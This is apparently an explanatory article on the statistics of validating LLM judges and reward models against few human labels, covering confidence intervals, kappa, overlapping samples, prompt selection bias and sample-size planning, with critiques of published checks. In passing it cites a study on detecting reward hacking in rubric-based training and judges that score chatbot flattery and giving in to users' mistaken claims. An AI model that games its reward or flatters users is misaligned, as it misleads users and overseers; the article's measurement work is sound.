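With 50 scores on each side, the gap must exceed about 27 percentage points to be significant. If both distributions are normal, a bias of 0.25σ produces a true gap of only 10 points, and a grader with half the human spread produces one of 16 points, so the test will usually miss both faults. Lowering the threshold to 10 points requires about 370 scores on each side.

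These thresholds assume two independent samples. If the grader and people scored the same items and tend to agree, significant results are even rarer. More data would help the test detect a difference between the histograms, but graders A, B and C have exactly the same histogram as the human scores, so they would pass with any number of items.

### Confidence intervals for published checks

A correlation is more informative than either kind of test of means, but it also varies between samples. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% interval:

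1. Convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3).
3. Convert both results back to correlations with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

*VERIWEB* (2025), a test of AI agents that search the web, reports a correlation of 0.92 between an LLM judge and people on 50 responses. Fisher's transformation converts this correlation to z = 1.59, with a margin of 0.29, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.95 for the correlation.

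*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) checked 40 of GPT-5's scores for answers about Swiss companies. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), two PhD students rated 50 texts of each of three kinds. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated 54 submissions for each of three tasks. The table adds intervals to the papers' published figures.

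| Check | Items | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VERIWEB* | 50 | 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| Capozzi and Helbing | 40 | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| *Measuring LLM Novelty*, CoPoet | 50 | 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.76 |
| *Measuring LLM Novelty*, TinyStories | 50 | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| *Measuring LLM Novelty*, MacGyver | 50 | 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| *Rating the Pitch*, image generation | 54 | 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.73 |
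| *Rating the Pitch*, outreach | 54 | 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.42 |
| *Rating the Pitch*, acronyms | 54 | 0.16 | −0.12 to 0.41 |

The last three are rank correlations, so their intervals are rougher.

The interval for Capozzi and Helbing's judge includes graders of very different accuracy. If the judge's scores had the same mean and spread as the human scores, its mean squared error would be 0.94σ² at a correlation of 0.53 and 0.32σ² at 0.84. Always giving the average human score would have an error of σ², so a judge at the low end would be hardly better. Capozzi and Helbing use the judge to compare systems. Their system's average score was 0.83, against 0.26 for the best conventional search method. A rough judge can detect a difference that large, unless it strongly favours one type of system.

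*Measuring LLM Novelty* concludes that its correlations "confirm the validity" of the judge's scores. These correlations show that the judge's scores rise with the human scores, but on the TinyStories texts the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.30. For two of the three tasks in *Rating the Pitch*, the data don't rule out a correlation of zero.

Some authors report intervals. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) plots them for 13 studies, whose correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69.

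### An interval for kappa, and why several labels or answers count for fewer

A rough standard error for kappa, with P as the observed agreement and E as the agreement expected by chance, is:

standard error = √(P(1 − P)/n) / (1 − E)

For the judge's kappa of 0.71 in *EUDAIMONIA*, based on 180 comparisons, this gives an interval from 0.60 to 0.82. But the 180 comparisons came from only 90 chatbot responses, each labeled by two people. When both people gave the same label, the judge agreed with both or neither, so the second comparison added no independent information about the judge.

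The published percentages imply that the two people agreed on 80 of the 90 responses, and that the judge agreed with both on 73, with one on 10 and with neither on 7. The two comparisons for each response overlap, so treating each response as one unit widens the interval to between 0.58 and 0.84, about what 118 independent comparisons would give.

The same thing happens when a validation set contains several answers to each prompt. If the grader misunderstands a prompt, it may misjudge all the answers to it. With m answers per prompt, and a correlation of c between errors on answers to the same prompt, the number of independent items is roughly:

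effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1)c)

If c is 0.3, 200 answers from 20 prompts have an effective sample size of 54. CogEvol's 128 pages came from eight prompts, so their effective sample size would be 32 if c were 0.2.

Several ratings of the same item also give overlapping information. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) has 16 experts and an LLM judge rate ten items on four dimensions, and counts this as 40 observations. If an item's errors on the four dimensions have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 observations give as much information as 16 independent ones. Averaging over 16 experts makes the human ratings more reliable, but there are still only ten items.

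Adding new prompts to a validation set is usually more useful than adding more answers to existing prompts. But measuring how well a grader ranks answers to the same prompt requires at least two answers per prompt.

### Reward models and judges built or checked with few labels

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict the taste of individual researchers. Two PhD researchers and three LLMs each rated 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a reward model on 320 requests and tested it on the other 80. They measured how often the model ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as the rater, leaving out pairs that a human rater had rated equally. This measure suits the reward models' intended use, training a language model with GRPO.

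| Whose ratings | Model trained on that person's ratings | Model trained on the other person's ratings | Models trained on the LLMs' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54% to 67% |
| PhD 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 46% to 62% |

Both reward models clearly do better than guessing. Each request's five ideas make ten pairs, so the 80 requests provide at most 800. The margin of error for PhD 1's model would be about ±3 points if all the pairs were independent and about ±9 if each request counted only once. The true margin is probably between the two.

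It is less clear that PhD 1's model learned that person's own taste, because the model trained on PhD 2's ratings did almost as well. Gu and colleagues calculated intervals for comparisons between reward models trained on LLMs' ratings. They resampled whole requests, which allows for the overlap between pairs, and the intervals extended about three points either side. An interval that wide would include zero around PhD 1's difference of 1.9 points, but not around PhD 2's difference of 5.3 points.

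Each PhD researcher compared 30 pairs of ideas, with one idea in each pair from the language model trained for them and the other from GPT-4.1. PhD 1 preferred the trained model's idea in 19 pairs and PhD 2 in 17. The 95% intervals for these preference rates run from 46% to 78% and from 39% to 73%, so neither result rules out an even split.

Other developers also build graders from few labels:

- *AutoMetrics* (2025) builds automatic measures of quality from about 80 labeled examples and reports moderate correlations with human ratings. It warns that expanding data from a few sources can produce measures that reflect quirks of the dataset.
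- *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trains reward models for simulated robots on 100 ratings per person, with seven people for one robot and six for another. It then trains a controller with each reward model and measures the controller's performance. This tests the reward models in their actual use, although with few people.
- *GFRIEND* (2025) reports that its reward models, trained on small datasets, perform as well as ones trained on large datasets.

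A grader trained on few labels still needs as many validation labels as any other, because the precision of a validation check doesn't depend on how the developer made the grader.

Some projects check a grader on very few items. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the paper's authors divided up the responses from 24 sampled evaluation steps and scored them. The automated score differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the paper calls the automated score a "high-fidelity reference signal". Whether 0.095 is good depends on how much the human scores varied. If they were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.12, giving every response the average human score would have produced about the same average error.

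*DualEval* (2026) tests a proprietary and a public reward model on the same pairs of answers in four categories, with 120 to 376 pairs in each. It concludes that the proprietary model agrees with people substantially better in all four. In three categories, the difference is significant however the two models' errors overlap. In the fourth, the proprietary model was right on 71.5% of 200 pairs and the public one on 65.5%, a difference of 12 pairs. That difference is significant only if exactly one model was right on fewer than about 38 pairs. On 195 coding pairs, the public model's accuracy was 57.3%, with an interval from about 50% to 64%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

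#### Checks that rely on means or histograms

In an appendix, *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares seven LLM judges' average scores for university-level mathematical proofs with the experts' average of 0.795. It credits GPT-5.2 Pro with "the highest fidelity to the human ground truth" because its average, 0.830, was the closest. These averages support the claim that GPT-5.2 Pro was the least biased overall, but a judge with a closer average could still be worse at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

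*Uniworld-V2* (2025) compares histograms of several reward models' scores for edited images with a histogram of human scores, and treats similarity as a sign that a model shares people's preferences. It also checks whether the models score edits that people called good higher than edits they called bad. The second check is much better evidence because it compares the scores with human labels for the same images.

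*PRAIB* (2026) compares LLMs' ratings of scientific papers with those of human reviewers. DeepSeek's ratings cluster at 2 and 8, and the paper concludes that rankings based on them would be almost entirely uninformative. The distribution of ratings can't show this, because a grader that gave 2 to the worse half of papers and 8 to the better half would have a correlation of about 0.8 with normally distributed human ratings. *PRAIB* also suggests that some LLMs' ratings would need normalizing or distribution matching before they could replace human ones, but neither would improve a poor ranking.

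### Choosing a prompt on the validation set

Developers often try several prompts or models and keep the one that agrees best with the human labels. If they then report its agreement on the same labels, the result is too high on average, because the best score was probably partly due to chance.

Suppose 20 prompts all produce graders with a true correlation of 0.60, and a developer tests them on the same 50 items. Each measured correlation would typically miss the true value by about 0.09. If these errors were independent, the highest of the 20 measured correlations would average about 0.77. Because the prompts share the same items, their errors are related, and if the correlation between errors were 0.5, the highest would average about 0.72. On new items, the grader chosen for its high score would average a correlation of about 0.60.

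*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compares several LLM judges with average human ratings, picks the one with the smallest average error, and reports its agreement on the same ratings. The intraclass correlation is 0.746, with an interval from 0.640 to 0.830 that doesn't account for the selection. The effect of selection may be small here, since the selected judge didn't have the highest correlation. Gu and colleagues similarly used accuracy on the 80 test requests to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so their reported accuracies are probably slightly too high.

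The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of labels and measure agreement once on another. Arawjo notes that developers of LLM judges rarely keep these sets separate, although doing so is standard elsewhere in machine learning. If they change the prompt after seeing the final result, they need new labels.

### A sample with the wrong range

For its check, *VERIWEB* divided the judge's scale from 0 to 10 into five bands and took ten responses from each, instead of drawing a random sample of all responses. This shows how the judge performs across the whole scale, but it makes the sample more varied than a typical set of responses if most responses get similar scores.

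If the relationship between scores and labels is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation in another set of responses is:

new correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the sample, and u is the standard deviation of the judge's scores in the other set divided by their standard deviation in the sample. When u is 0.5, a correlation of 0.92 in the sample becomes 0.76 in the other set.

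The human and judge scores fell in the same band for only 24 of the 50 responses. They matched on all ten responses in the top band and eight of the ten in the bottom band, but on only six of the 30 in between. People gave higher scores than the judge did to nine of the ten responses it scored from 6 to just below 8. The high correlation depends heavily on the easy cases at both ends.

A narrow range has the opposite effect. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports almost no correlation between human and LLM marking of different models' answers in Japanese. The models' accuracy was near 25% by human marking, and there were only four open-ended questions. The paper sensibly recommends more human checking rather than dismissing the judge as useless.

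### Rare cases

If 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a dangerous error, a random sample of 100 answers contains two such errors on average and has a 13% chance of containing none.

Even if an evaluator checks n random items and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Suppose a grader passes 9,800 of 10,000 answers and correctly fails the other 200. If an evaluator checks 300 random passed answers and finds nothing wrong, about 1% of the passed answers could still be bad. That would be 98 answers, or about a third of all the bad ones.

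Evaluators can collect more of the cases that matter. *EUDAIMONIA*'s first check pooled nine kinds of harmful behaviour, some of which had few examples. A second check used 20 new responses for each kind. The main judge's kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.65, and was only 0.42 for giving in to users' mistaken claims and 0.44 for flattery. The kappa for another judge, GPT-5.4, fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The figures for single behaviours are very uncertain, with a margin of at least ±0.26 for flattery, but they suggest where to look for problems, which the pooled figure did not.

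A validation set can also leave out whole systems or conditions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to score 480 responses from several models. Its author checked the judge only on Claude Opus 4.7's own responses in one condition and found a kappa of 0.79. The author acknowledges that this doesn't fully validate the judge for the other models and conditions.

### Choosing the sample size

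Suppose a company wants a judge to score individual chatbot answers from 1 to 5. It can plan the validation set as follows:

1. Choose a measure that fits the use. Individual scores matter here, so the company uses the correlation with human labels and also checks for bias in the mean.
2. Set the lowest acceptable value before collecting labels. The company requires a correlation of 0.70, as testing organizations do for essay-scoring engines.
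3. Estimate the true value from a small pilot. The company expects 0.80.
4. Calculate how many independent answers it needs for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval will be above 0.70. With z from Fisher's method, the number is ((1.96 + 0.84) / (z(0.80) − z(0.70)))² + 3. The two z values are 1.099 and 0.867, which gives 150.
5. Allow for overlap. With three answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the company multiplies 150 by 1.4 and gets 210 answers, from 70 prompts.
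6. Set aside other labels, including those from the pilot, for choosing the judge's prompt.

The number of answers needed depends heavily on the estimate in step 3. If the true correlation were 0.90, about 25 independent answers would be enough, but at 0.75 the company would need about 700. Approving a grader close to the minimum takes so many answers that the company might do better to improve the grader first.

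The same 210 answers can be used to test whether the judge's mean score matches the human mean. If the judge's scores vary as much as the human scores and have a correlation of 0.80 with them, the 90% interval for the bias extends about 0.085σ on either side of the estimate. An unbiased judge would then have about a 79% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 0.15σ.

If 2% of answers contain dangerous errors, the 210 answers will include only about four such answers. If the judge catches around 90% of these errors, the company needs about 35 examples to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. Finding 35 by random sampling would take roughly 1,750 answers, so the company should also look for them in places such as user complaints, and report the results for answers found this way separately.
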